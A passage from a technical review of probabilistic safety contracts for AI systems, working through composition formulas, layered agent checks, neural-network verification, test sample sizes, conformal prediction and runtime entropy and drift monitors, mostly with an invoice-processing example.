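The office could also run the two components together on real invoices and count the wrong drafts. It would notice a failure rate of 20% within a day. But it would have to restart the count whenever somebody replaced either component, which removes much of the reason for having contracts. The result would also still be an average over the invoices of that period. Retesting only the payment component, on the extractor's outputs instead of made-up inputs, takes less work and measures the conditional probability used in the product formula.

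Testing the whole system is probably the best choice for a short, fixed chain like this one, since the office has to examine its real invoices anyway. But nobody can test every combination when an agent can combine hundreds of tools in any order. Engineers then have to rely on worst-case limits where they can prove them, and on assumptions about the mix of inputs where someone can monitor it.

### Votes and routers in CRSA-1

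CRSA-1 has four operators for combining contracts. The sequential operator covers chains. The parallel operator covers several components that work on the same input, with a fixed rule for merging their outputs. If the merged output is correct whenever at most f of the n components fail, and each fails independently with a probability of at most δ, Fields limits the failure probability by the chance that more than f fail:

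Σ C(n, j) · δʲ(1 − δ)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from f + 1 to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j components out of n. For example, suppose three extractors read each invoice and a majority vote decides the amount. With δ = 0.01, the probability that at least two fail is about 0.0003, so a single extractor fails over thirty times as often as the vote. Voting works here because two correct extractors output the same number. It works less well for free text, where two good summaries rarely match word for word and the merging rule needs a test for whether they agree.

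The calculation also depends on components failing independently, which is doubtful for AI models. As Bensalem and colleagues point out, frontier language models share much of their training data, so using a different model for each task doesn't make their failures fully independent. Three extractors may all wrongly return the subtotal on the same confusing invoice.

Fields adjusts for this with a correlation factor ρ, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 for components that always fail together. For n components, it adds C(n, 2) · ρδ² to the failure probability. If the three extractors always fail together, this gives about 0.0003 + 0.0003 = 0.0006. But the true rate is 0.01, because three extractors that always fail together are no better than one.

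The error comes from the term δ². By Fields's own definition of ρ, two components with equal failure rates fail together with probability

δ² + ρδ(1 − δ)

The correction should therefore contain δ(1 − δ), which is about 100 times as large as δ² here. Fields has a separate rule that treats components as a single point of failure when ρ exceeds 0.9, but it doesn't help at or just below that threshold. At ρ = 0.9, any two of the extractors fail together with a probability of 0.009, so the vote fails at least that often, while Fields's formula gives less than 0.0006. The operators can therefore overstate a system's safety when votes are correlated, even if the component contracts are correctly calibrated, contrary to what Fields claims.

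If the office doesn't know how the extractors' failures are correlated, it can only rely on a much weaker limit. Three extractors with δ = 0.01 produce an average of 0.03 failures per invoice, and the vote goes wrong only if at least two of them fail, so it fails with a probability of at most 0.015. The probability reaches this limit if the failures always come in pairs, so a vote of three can be less reliable than a single extractor.

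The conditional operator covers a router that sends each input to one of several components. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that belong to class i, μᵢ the probability that the router sends such an input to the wrong component, and εᵢⱼ the extra failure probability when component j receives an input of class i. With δ_R for the router's own failures, Fields's formula is

δ_R + Σ pᵢ · [(1 − μᵢ)δᵢ + μᵢ · max(δⱼ + εᵢⱼ)]

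where the maximum runs over the wrong components j. Suppose 90% of the invoices are printed and go to a small model with δ = 0.001, and 10% are handwritten and go to a large model with δ = 0.01. The router never fails outright, but it misroutes 1% of the printed invoices and 5% of the handwritten ones. The large model can read print equally well, so that mistake adds no extra risk, but the small model fails on an additional half of the handwritten invoices it receives. The total is 0.0044. More than half of it comes from misrouted handwritten invoices, which make up only one invoice in 200. Fields makes the same point in general terms: sending hard inputs to a weak model is dangerous, while sending easy inputs to a strong model merely wastes money.

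The averaging problem returns because the failure probability depends on the shares pᵢ. If handwritten invoices rise from 10% to 30% of the post, the failure probability rises from 0.0044 to 0.0111, even though the router and the models have not changed.

The router's assumption is also wrong. Fields requires the assumptions of all the components to hold together, which is right for a vote because every voter gets the same input. With a router, the small model's contract assumes a printed invoice and the large model's assumes a handwritten one. No invoice is both, so if the assumptions apply to single inputs, the combined contract never applies. The assumption should instead be that each input meets the assumption of the component meant for its class.

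### Loops and the safety budget

The recursive operator covers a component that works on its own earlier output, such as an agent that revises the monthly payments report again and again. Some feedback step, such as a program that adds an accountant's comments, turns each version into the next input. If every version that meets the guarantee leads to an input that meets the assumption, Fields's limit for K iterations is

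1 − (1 − δ)ᴷ

which is about Kδ when δ is small. This sets a limit on the number of iterations. With δ = 0.0001 and a target of 0.01, the agent may revise the report 100 times, since 100 iterations give 0.00995 and 101 give slightly more than 0.01.

Fields says that the iterations are independent, but this doesn't follow, because an agent that misunderstands a comment in one round may well misunderstand it again in the next. The example doesn't need independence. If each of 100 rounds fails with probability 0.0001, the chance that any of them fails is at most 0.01, however the failures are related. The example does need δ to hold in every round, and tests on first drafts don't establish that it holds in late rounds, when the agent has a long history of earlier versions to read.

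Fields gives a different formula for feedback that doesn't always preserve the assumption. If the feedback breaks the assumption with a probability of at most γ, and the loss of the guarantee shrinks by the factor γ at each iteration, the limit is

δ · (1 − γᴷ) / (1 − γ)

The two formulas should agree at γ = 0, where the feedback never breaks the assumption, but the first gives about Kδ and the second gives δ. For K = 100 revisions and δ = 0.0001, the first gives 0.00995 and the second gives 0.0001.

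The likely cause is that γ stands for two different things. The second formula is the sum δ + γδ + γ²δ and so on, which describes an error that shrinks by the factor γ in each round while a new error of size δ appears. This works for the error left in the final version, but it doesn't give the probability that some round went wrong, which the first formula bounds. Elsewhere Fields sets γ equal to the sensitivity of the component times the sensitivity of the feedback step. A sensitivity of 0.01 means that the output changes by one hundredth as much as the input, and this has no fixed connection to how often an assumption fails.

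If γ is the probability of breaking the assumption, the second formula can be badly wrong. With γ = 0.01, it gives a limit of about 0.0001 on the failure probability of 100 revisions. But the 99 feedback steps between them will break the assumption about once on average, and after that the agent's guarantee no longer applies. Applying the chain formula to the whole loop gives a limit of 0.63. Engineers should use that calculation unless they can show that later rounds repair earlier errors.

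If neither case applies, Fields forbids a certificate for the whole system. The engineer has to change the loop or split it into stages with a new attestation between them. Fields also divides the validity horizon of a looping component by the number of iterations, K, so a 24-hour contract lasts 14.4 minutes in a loop of 100 iterations. The proof for the operator doesn't explain this division, and suppliers don't change their layouts faster because an agent runs more often.

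A safety budget is a limit Δ on the whole system's violation probability, which engineers divide among the components. Fields compares it to the privacy budget in differential privacy, where each database query uses up part of a fixed allowance for revealing personal data. Ten stages that each have a violation probability of δ = 0.001 use about 0.01 in total, and an agent that takes 100 such steps uses about 0.1. The system keeps a running total, and once it exceeds Δ, downstream components must refuse the system's outputs.

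The running total is the sum of the failure probabilities in the contracts, not a count of actual failures. In a fixed chain, engineers can calculate it before the system processes its first invoice. It is more useful for agents, which may take 5 steps on one task and 500 on another, because engineers can stop a run when the total reaches a set limit.

The comparison with privacy does not extend to refilling the budget, which Fields allows after a new attestation of the component contracts. If an agent takes 100 steps at δ = 0.0001, gets a new attestation and then takes another 100, the probability that at least one step went wrong is still about 0.02. The attestation can confirm that the agent is the right software in good condition, but it doesn't correct a wrong figure from step 40. Somebody has to check the report itself to recover some of the lost assurance.

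Fields's rule for dividing the budget also penalises redundancy. Each component must receive at least its own δ, and the rule combines the allocations as if every component had to succeed. Three voting extractors with δ = 0.01 use 0.0297 of the budget, while a single extractor uses 0.01. Under Fields's other definition of the budget, which counts each operator's result, the vote uses only 0.0003 if the extractors fail independently. An engineer who follows the allocation rule would save budget by replacing the vote with a single extractor, even though that makes the system less safe.

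### A three-layer contract for agents

Bensalem and colleagues apply probabilistic contracts to a single agent instead of a chain of models. They argue that no single check can make an agent safe, because the facts that matter become known at different times. Their example is a robot in a care home that a language model controls. A caregiver tells it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods. The model's plan passes through three layers:

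- The user layer checks the plan before the robot looks at its surroundings. It assumes that an authorised person gave the instruction, and guarantees that the plan visits only permitted rooms, handles the water correctly and breaks no policy. It would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on.
- The operational layer checks whether the robot's current surroundings are among those for which engineers certified it. It blocks the visit to Room 15 because of a medical procedure, and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor.
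- The functional layer controls the robot while it moves. It guarantees that the robot collides with nothing and keeps the force of its arm below a limit, and it stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

Each layer's guarantee is the assumption of the layer below it, from the user layer to the operational layer to the functional layer. Information also travels back up. When the robot detects that someone has moved the furniture in Room 18, the functional layer reports it and the user layer can request a new plan.

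Let p_U, p_O and p_F be the probabilities that the user, operational and functional layers keep their guarantees. Bensalem and colleagues set them to 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for illustration and calculate the probability that all three hold in four ways:

| Method | Information required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| p_U + p_O + p_F − 2 | the three marginals | at least 0.770 |
| the same, plus the probability that each pair of layers fails together | marginals and pairs | "at least" 0.830 |
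| inclusion–exclusion | marginals, pairs and the probability that all three fail together | 0.826 |
| chain rule: p_U, times p_O given U, times p_F given U and O | conditional probabilities | 0.857 |

The second row is an upper bound, not a lower bound, because the second method overstates the system's probability of success when all three layers can fail together. Its value exceeds the result in the third row, which is supposed to be exact. The third and fourth rows also disagree, although both methods are exact. If each pair of layers fails together with probability 0.02, as Bensalem and colleagues assume, the operational layer succeeds in about 91.6% of the cases where the user layer does, but they use 94% in the chain rule. These numbers could not all be true of one robot, so the comparison doesn't show that the chain rule gives a better result.

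The chain rule is sound, and it addresses the averaging problem better than Fields's formulas do. It requires the operational layer's success rate on plans the user layer has approved, rather than on a separate test set. It also shows that a sequence, where every layer must succeed, succeeds more often when failures are correlated, because failures that fall on the same plans leave more plans unaffected. In a vote, the same overlap removes the benefit of having several voters.

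Bensalem and colleagues also claim that strengthening one layer cannot compensate for a gap in another, but this is true only of large gaps. With their figures, if p_O falls to 0.75, raising both of the other probabilities to 0.99 lifts the first bound only to 0.73, still below the original 0.77. But if p_O falls by one percentage point and p_U rises by one, the first bound stays the same. Engineers can make such trades, just as they can move a safety budget between components.

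Bensalem and colleagues argue from three requirements that three layers are the minimum. Someone must authorise the plan before the robot acts, using only information available before it observes the world. Whether the surroundings are suitable depends on sensor data that arrives later, and whether the movements are safe depends on the path the robot takes, which doesn't exist until it moves. In their view, any design with fewer than three separate checks either breaks one of these requirements or performs all three checks inside one component without showing the boundaries.

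The argument is valid but proves less than the paper's title suggests. A single program that performs all three checks at the right times counts as three hidden layers, so no such program could be a counterexample. The first requirement also excludes a reasonable design, in which the robot reads its sensors and then checks both the plan and the room before it moves. Such a robot would still take no unauthorised action. The argument for visible boundaries is still good, since auditors can't measure the success rate of a check that they can't tell apart from the others. It is less clear how well the scheme fits agents that only use software. A payment draft has no physical path, although an engineer could treat the agent's sequence of tool calls as one.

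Some researchers would train safety into the model instead of using contracts, for example by rewarding it for answers that people prefer. Bensalem and colleagues see training as a complement to contracts and doubt that it can replace them where someone has to certify the system, though they leave the question open. Others would prefer a yes-or-no guarantee. Bensalem and colleagues agree where one is achievable, but think that random outputs and unreliable sensors rule it out for the system as a whole. They answer the objection that three checks take too long by restricting the scheme to agents that have enough time to plan. They concede that the scheme ensures safety but not usefulness, since a layer that blocked every plan would satisfy its contract. A separate system, VeriGuard, stopped nearly all attacks in tests without greatly reducing the number of tasks completed, which suggests that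 the conflict between safety and usefulness is manageable, but nobody has a theory of it.

Anyone who wants to use the bounds faces several open problems. Standard statistical methods assume independent samples, but each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it. The uncertainty also grows as engineers combine estimates from more layers. If the operational layer's conditional success rate is really 0.90 rather than 0.94, the chain-rule result drops from 0.857 to 0.821. When a company updates its language model, it has to estimate all the probabilities again. Bensalem and colleagues therefore describe their bounds as a target for certification, not as certificates usable today.

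In classical contracts, the guarantee lapses completely even when an assumption fails only slightly. Bensalem and colleagues would like contracts in which a small violation weakens the guarantee proportionately. This requires a measure of how far one behaviour is from another. Engineers have such measures for speeds and distances, but not for meaning. For example, "pay €5,016" and "pay €50.16" are almost identical as text, but the first amount is a hundred times the second.

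The scheme also covers only one agent. The user layer checks that an authorised person gave the instruction, but it doesn't check messages from other agents, which can spread false beliefs without containing any obviously malicious instruction. Bensalem and colleagues propose adding a layer to trace every instruction back to a verified person. The invoice office would need something similar, because its payment component gets the payee and the amount from another model, which takes them from a document that a stranger sent.

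## How can a neural component be shown to keep its guarantee?

The failure limits calculated so far are only as reliable as the evidence for each component's δ. Before deployment, engineers can prove that a network keeps its guarantee on every permitted input, or they can test it on a sample of inputs and infer a limit on its failure rate. A proof gives the worst-case limit that still holds when components are composed, but engineers can currently prove only guarantees that can be written as a formula, and only for fairly small networks.

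### Splitting the proof

A safety property usually concerns a whole system, while a neural-network solver examines only the network. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, connect the two with a tool called Vehicle. Let N be the network, S the ordinary software around it and W a model of the physical world, so that W(S(N)) is the whole system. To prove a system property Φ, they look for a network specification ψ such that

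ψ(N), and for every function f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f)))

A solver proves that the network N satisfies ψ. People then use a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument, to prove that the system meets its safety property Φ with any function that satisfies ψ. This is the chain rule again, with ψ as the intermediate condition. For a car in a crosswind, Φ is the property that the car never leaves the road, and ψ is a pair of inequalities relating the network's steering output to its last two sensor readings.

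Their larger case is a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. A network receives the patient's current drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs the next dose. The system property is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the device gives. The proof goes as follows:

1. The researchers model the body. Each dose raises the concentration to a peak, after which it decays, and the total concentration is the sum over all doses.
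2. They restrict the timing. The device must wait until the previous dose has peaked, so the concentration is no longer rising when it gives the next one.
3. They specify the network. For every permitted input, the current concentration plus the peak of the new dose must not exceed the limit. If the limit is 40 units and the patient is at 25, the new dose may add at most 15.
4. They train a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 nodes, or about 9,000 parameters. A solver called Marabou proves that it meets the specification for all inputs in certain ranges, such as ages from 18 to 89 and temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C.
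5. They prove the system safe in the proof assistant Rocq, in about 1,200 lines, by induction on the number of doses. After each new dose, the earlier doses contribute no more than they did at that moment, and the new one adds at most its peak. The specification keeps the sum within the limit.

The theorem covers any number of doses. By contrast, Daggitt and colleagues note that tools that analyse a network and its surroundings together can rarely handle more than a few hundred time steps.

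The result still depends on a simple model of the body and on the solver, whose answer Rocq accepts without checking. Marabou's proof holds only for the rates of drug absorption and elimination that the researchers entered, but the Rocq proof works for any two different positive rates, so a patient with other rates needs only a new solver run. The proof rules out an overdose but does not show that the device treats the infection, because a network that always outputs a dose of zero would also satisfy the specification.

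### What solvers can prove

A solver can prove a bound on a network's output by splitting the problem into cases. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and an engineer wants to prove that the output stays below 1.5 for x between −1 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding the upper bounds only shows that the output is at most 2. The solver then splits the problem at x = 0. In each half, one term is always zero, so the output is at most 1 and the property holds. A large network has many such terms, and each further split can double the number of cases.

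The solver α,β-CROWN combines these two techniques, bounding and splitting, and runs them on graphics processors. It came first among thirteen tools in the 2026 round of the field's annual competition, as reported by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. The smallest network has about 100 parameters and the largest has 138 million. Four of the benchmarks are:

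| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| flight controller | 275 | 6 | the controller is stable within a given region |
| remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | the estimate stays in a range, or changes in the right direction |
| small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | the label stays the same if each pixel changes by at most 1/255 |
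| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | the label stays the same if chosen pixels change, from one pixel to all of them |

The organisers set these problems, and a tool scores nothing on a problem if it runs out of time. Including a network with 138 million parameters therefore doesn't mean that solvers can prove much about it. Some of the problems for that network change only a single pixel, which leaves far fewer cases to examine.

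The vision transformers are the closest of these in architecture to a language model. To make verification feasible, their designers used only two or three layers and replaced a standard normalisation step with a simpler one. The models classify about 60% of test images correctly. A solver can prove that small changes to an image will not change the label a model gives it, but that label may still be wrong.

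### Finding the specification

In the dosing case, people worked out the network specification by hand. Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues developed a way to compute such a specification, and in 2023 applied the method to an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. They analysed the controller and the aircraft's motion without the perception network, and derived which sequences of position estimates would keep the aircraft safe. Those sequences define the weakest assumption that the rest of the system can make about the network, and any network that meets it will keep the aircraft safe.

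Engineers can use such an assumption as a target for training and testing, or check it while the aircraft moves. Proving in advance that a network meets it is harder, because the correct estimate depends on the aircraft's actual position, and no formula defines which images a camera could take from there.

One of the competition's benchmarks, on a similar taxiing controller, avoids the problem by replacing the camera with a second network that generates the images. Its inputs are the aircraft's offset and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The solver treats the generator and the controller as one network with only four inputs and about 203,000 parameters. The proof covers every image the generator can produce from inputs in the given range, but a real camera may capture others, such as one with a puddle across the centre line.

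The invoice extractor has a worse version of this problem. To prove part (c) of its guarantee, that the amount is the total due, an engineer would need a formula that gives the total due for any possible scan. A program that could evaluate that formula would already be a perfect extractor. The engineer could instead prove that a small smudge never changes the extracted amount, but an extractor that returns the subtotal from both the clean and the smudged scan would satisfy that property too.

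Size is a further obstacle. The competition's only language benchmark uses sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 input numbers, while large language models have billions of parameters. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) identify both scale and specification as obstacles. They recommend that engineers focus formal reasoning on the components and properties where they can define correctness.

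For the extractor, that means the wrapper code, whose two lookups enforce parts (a) and (b) whatever the model outputs. In Vehicle's terms, ψ places no requirement on the network, so an engineer can prove (a) and (b) for every function f with ordinary program verification. The proof remains valid when the office replaces the model, although the wrapper will refuse more outputs from a worse model. For (c), the office needs people to read a sample of invoices and compare their totals with the extractor's.

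### How many tests a small δ needs

If a component fails with probability δ on each input, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most δ, the office needs enough failure-free tests to bring this probability down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − δ) ≈ 3/δ

For δ = 0.0001, which Fields calls typical for an entropy contract, n is about 30,000 tests. At 10,000 invoices a month, the office would need three months to receive that many, and finding the totals by hand would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each. The number of tests needed rises to about 47,000 with one failure and about 63,000 with two.

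A component that only just meets its promise, with a true failure rate of 0.0001, has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure. Even at a tenth of that rate, the chance is only 74%. A supplier who wants to support a small δ by testing alone therefore needs a component much better than the contract requires, or a much larger sample.

The tests must also be independent. Suppose the extractor reads each supplier's layout either always correctly or always incorrectly. Then 30,000 invoices from 1,000 suppliers amount to only 1,000 tests of how it handles a new supplier, which support a limit of about 0.003.

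Confidence also decreases along a chain. If ten suppliers each establish their δ independently with 95% confidence, the probability that all ten limits are correct may be as low as 60%. For 95% confidence in the whole chain, each supplier needs about 99.5%, which raises the number of failure-free tests from 30,000 to 53,000 per component.

### Combining proofs with tests

Engineers can test less by proving whatever they can and testing only the rest. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this. For each contract, the user supplies a proof in the proof assistant Lean, a set of simulated runs or an explicit assumption. The tool converts each into a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds, with a confidence level. It then combines the bounds and records which evidence supports which claim.

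Their main example is an emergency-braking system that must keep a car from getting too close to the one in front. A radar, a laser and a camera each estimate the distance, and the system uses the median of the three. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer does so if there is no rain or snow. The evidence comes from several places:

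- If both manufacturers' conditions hold, two of the three estimates are accurate, so the median is accurate too. The researchers prove this in Lean. It covers 35% of the scenarios.
- For the other 65%, they test the distance estimate in simulation.
- They prove that a safety filter commands full braking whenever the estimated distance is too short, whatever the ordinary speed controller wants to do.
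- They assume that the speedometer is accurate, and that full braking slows the car as expected with a probability of at least 99%.

After eight hours of simulation, the tool established with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Without the manufacturers' guarantees, the same amount of testing gave a lower bound of 91.55%. The tool exceeded that bound in 15 minutes when it used the guarantees.

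In a second case, a drone flies along a wall in the wind and must keep clear of the wall and the ground without staying too far away. The sensors and motors have guarantees for the conditions in 53% of the scenarios, and the tool counts these scenarios as successes without simulating them. The same eight hours therefore cover about twice as many scenarios as testing alone. The lower limit on the success rate after eight hours was 99.81%, compared with 99.61% for testing alone, both at 99.9% confidence. The permitted failure rate fell by about half, as expected.

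The gain therefore depends on the manufacturers' promises. If the laser is less accurate in dry weather than its manufacturer claims, the 94.59% may be wrong, and the simulations won't reveal it because the tool skips those scenarios. The case studies also provide limited evidence about neural components, because Vin and colleagues test no trained network. They model the camera, which stands for a machine-learning system, by adding random noise to the true distance, and they model the other sensors in a similar way. They leave the difference between simulation and reality for future work.

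An engineer must convert these limits before using them in the chain formula. ScenicProver counts a run as a success if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails, whereas Fields's δ is the failure rate among only the runs in which the assumption holds. Suppose a component is meant for handwritten invoices, which make up 2% of the post, and misreads half of them. ScenicProver's probability of success would be 99%, because the component breaks the contract on only 1% of the post, but δ would be 0.5. To get a limit on δ, the engineer must divide the permitted failure rate by the probability that the assumption holds.

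### Conformal prediction

Testing estimates how often a component violates a fixed guarantee, whereas conformal prediction takes an acceptable failure rate and calculates how conservative the output must be to achieve it.

Suppose the extractor scores every amount printed on an invoice, giving higher scores to amounts that look less like the total due. The office records the score of the true total on each of 999 invoices whose totals it knows. For a failure rate of 1%, it uses the 990th smallest of these scores as a threshold. On a new invoice, the extractor outputs every amount that scores no higher than the threshold. This list contains the true total with probability at least 99%.

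The proof requires the new invoice to be exchangeable with the 999 old ones, which means that all orderings of the 1,000 invoices are equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 99% chance of being among the 990 lowest. The argument does not depend on how the model works or how good it is, although a bad model produces longer lists.

This gives the extractor a precise guarantee, but the payment component needs a single amount. The office could accept only lists with one entry and send the others to an accountant, but the 99% doesn't apply to the accepted invoices alone. If one invoice in five produces a single-entry list and all the errors fall on those invoices, 5% of the accepted amounts are wrong. The office would have to test the accepted invoices separately.

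Small failure rates need many examples here too. For δ = 0.0001, the office needs at least 9,999 invoices with known totals, because with fewer the method has to list every amount on the page. This is less than 30,000 only because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over the sets of known invoices the office might have drawn, and does not give 95% confidence in the threshold the office actually obtained.

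Exchangeability fails when the incoming invoices change, for example when suppliers install new invoicing software. The office can then recalibrate on recent invoices, but the guarantee doesn't cover those that arrived between the change and the recalibration. Zheng and colleagues cite research on conformal limits for perception that vary with the system's state, and suggest including them in the contract between a perception network and the software that uses its output.

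### Keeping evidence attached to a version

All this evidence concerns one version of a component, so the office must record which tests and proofs belong to which version. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes the Composable Assurance Framework, which attaches machine-readable claims to models, datasets and tools. Each claim has six fields: property, description, metric, value, evidence and context. For example, a claim might give an image classifier's accuracy under a certain attack as 0.85, for a named dataset and software version. The evidence field contains a link to the test log and a hash of the model file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.

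A program in the release process combines the claims and blocks any release that violates a written policy. When someone changes a component, the program repeats the checks only for that component and those that depend on it. For qualities without a good metric, such as whether a system reflects human values, Zhao would let the policy require a signed review by an expert. Such a review may be useful, but it doesn't provide a value of δ for the chain formula.

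The format makes claims easy to combine, but it doesn't ensure that the rule for combining them is valid. In one of Zhao's examples, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote, and a "conservative" rule gives the pair the lower score, 0.6. But there may be only 40% of inputs that both models get right. They may disagree on the rest, and a bad tie-breaking method could choose the wrong answer every time, so the guaranteed score is 0.4.

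Zhao reports a prototype and works through an example of a chatbot that looks up documents. The example is a proof of concept with illustrative figures, and it does not measure how many unsafe or safe releases the framework would block.

### What an update does to earlier evidence

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on new data, and quantization rounds them to fewer digits to save memory. Both produce a different function, so a proof about the old weights doesn't apply to it. Vehicle stores a hash of the network file with the solver's result so that the proof assistants Agda and Rocq can detect the change. An engineer must then rerun the solver, but can keep the 1,200 lines of Rocq because they apply to every network that meets the specification. For a language model, the hash should also cover the prompt and the wrapper code, since a new prompt can change the output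 as much as new weights can.

Test results don't carry over automatically either, but after quantization the office can often avoid labelling a new sample. If the old version fails with probability δ and the new version gives a different output with probability η, the new version fails with probability at most δ + η. To estimate η, the office runs both versions on the same invoices and counts the differences, which doesn't require knowing the true totals. If 30,000 independent invoices produce no difference, η is at most 0.0001 with 95% confidence. The competition's new specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows several networks in one property, so engineers can also use a solver to compare two versions of a small network.

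The comparison is less useful after a fine-tune, which is meant to change some outputs. If the new version differs on 5% of invoices, the limit rises to more than 0.05, even if every difference is an improvement. The office can have people check just the invoices on which the versions differ, or label a new sample. It shouldn't reuse invoices from the fine-tuning data, because the model may have memorised their totals.

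Vin and colleagues argue that after a change, engineers need to test or verify only the components that changed. This is true of worst-case proofs, but a δ estimated by sampling depends on the mix of inputs. If a new extractor changes the mix that reaches the payment component, the office has to measure that component's failure rate again, even though the component itself hasn't changed.

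## What is measured at each inference, and what does it show?

CRSA-1 adds evidence from each run to the evidence that tests and proofs provide before a component goes into use. The operator records several quantities at or around an inference and compares each with a limit set in the guarantee. These invariant measurements can expose a model that has broken down, such as an extractor that returns the same payee for every invoice, but they show very little about whether the amount extracted from a particular invoice is right.

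Fields turns five measurements into contracts. Each has a "typical δ", the probability that the measurement breaks its limit although its assumption holds:

| Measurement | Assumption | Limit | Typical δ | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| output entropy | inputs within the calibrated domain, sampling temperature in a set range | entropy given the input ≥ H_min | 10⁻⁴ | a sliding window of outputs |
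| gradient stability | batch statistics within two standard deviations of the baseline | size of the gradient ≤ β_max, no starved layer | 10⁻³ | training |
| input sensitivity | the input changes by at most ε_max | the output changes by at most L times as much | 10⁻³ | one input and its close variants |
| distribution drift | a baseline from the time of calibration | KL divergence from the baseline ≤ d_max | 10⁻³ | a sliding window of outputs |
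| thermal integrity | room temperature within the hardware's rating, cooling works | rate of memory errors ≤ φ_max, no slowdown from heat | 10⁻⁶ | the hardware during the inference |

Fields presents these as the five mandatory measurements of MAI-1, the specification for single models, but *The Model Attestation Interface (MAI-1)* (Fields, 2026) lists structural coherence as the fifth instead of input sensitivity. Structural coherence requires the model's Dirichlet energy to stay within a band. Dirichlet energy measures how sharply the model's internal representations change between similar inputs. If it is too low, the model barely distinguishes between inputs, and if it is too high, tiny changes in the input drastically alter the representation. CRSA-1 has no contract for structural coherence, so an operator who follows MAI-1 collects a measurement that the composition rules can't use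 and lacks input sensitivity, which they need.

MAI-1 also specifies what an operator must report but deliberately leaves open how to compute it, so any kind of model can comply. But two suppliers can report different quantities under the same name, and a buyer who compares their numbers may learn nothing.

### Output entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible outputs:

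H = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If the extractor gives €5,016 a probability of 0.99 and €4,180 a probability of 0.01, the entropy is 0.056 nats. If it gives each a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two options. An operator with access to the model's output probabilities can calculate the entropy with little compute and average it over recent inferences.

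Fields sets a floor on entropy because a model whose outputs collapse into repetition no longer responds to its input. Suppose the floor is 0.25 nats and the office averages entropy over 100 invoices. If the entropy is 0.30 nats on 99 invoices and the extractor returns a stock answer with zero entropy on the other, the average is 0.297 and the window passes. It would still pass with 16 stock answers and would fail with 17.

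A wrong amount does not necessarily lower the entropy. If the extractor splits its probability evenly between the total and the subtotal and picks the wrong one, its entropy of 0.69 raises the average. To catch doubtful amounts, the office would need a ceiling on the entropy of each output instead of a floor on the average. A ceiling would still miss confident mistakes, because an extractor that treats any printed amount as correct may give the subtotal a probability of 0.99, and its entropy would be just as low if it gave the total that probability.

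The two specifications also define entropy differently. MAI-1 uses the entropy of the model's outputs, H(Y), while CRSA-1 uses the entropy that remains once the input is known, H(Y given X). Suppose the office receives equally many invoices from each of 1,000 suppliers. A perfect extractor always returns the right payee, so H(Y) is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and H(Y given X) is zero. For a useless extractor that picks a payee at random, both are 6.9 nats. CRSA-1's floor would therefore reject the perfect extractor and accept the useless one, while MAI-1's floor would accept both.

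The quantity that does measure whether a model responds to its input is the difference between the two entropies, called mutual information:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y given X)

The score is 6.9 nats for the perfect extractor and zero for the useless one. An extractor that consistently swaps suppliers in pairs, naming each one as the other, would also score 6.9 nats because its outputs still depend entirely on the invoice.

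### Distribution drift

Drift is the difference between a model's recent outputs and a baseline. CRSA-1 measures it by KL divergence, where P is the recent distribution and Q the baseline:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln (P(y) / Q(y))

Fields (2026), in *The Distribution Drift Bound*, explains how to compute it from tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model outputs:

1. The operator runs the model on a validation set and counts how often each token appears.
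2. Tokens that never appeared get a tiny probability, because otherwise a single new token would make the divergence infinite.
3. The operator stores the counts in a compressed table of about 760 KB.
4. In production, a monitor counts the tokens in sliding windows of 1,000, 50,000 and 500,000 tokens. It reports the largest of the three divergences.

Long windows are necessary because a small sample never matches the baseline exactly. By Fields's estimate, a model that hasn't drifted still shows a divergence of about (V − 1) / 2W, where V is the number of tokens in regular use and W is the length of the window in tokens. If V is 10,000, W must be about 500,000 to reduce this noise to 0.01 nats. If the extractor outputs 25 tokens per invoice, that takes 20,000 invoices, or two months of post.

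Such a window reacts slowly. Fields calculates that after a severe shift of 1 nat, the model produces another 150,000 tokens before the longest window exceeds a limit of 0.3 nats. The office would process 6,000 invoices in that time, about 18 days. The delay could be longer, because Fields's calculation uses a weighted average of the divergences before and after the shift, and the true divergence of the mixed window can't be higher than that average.

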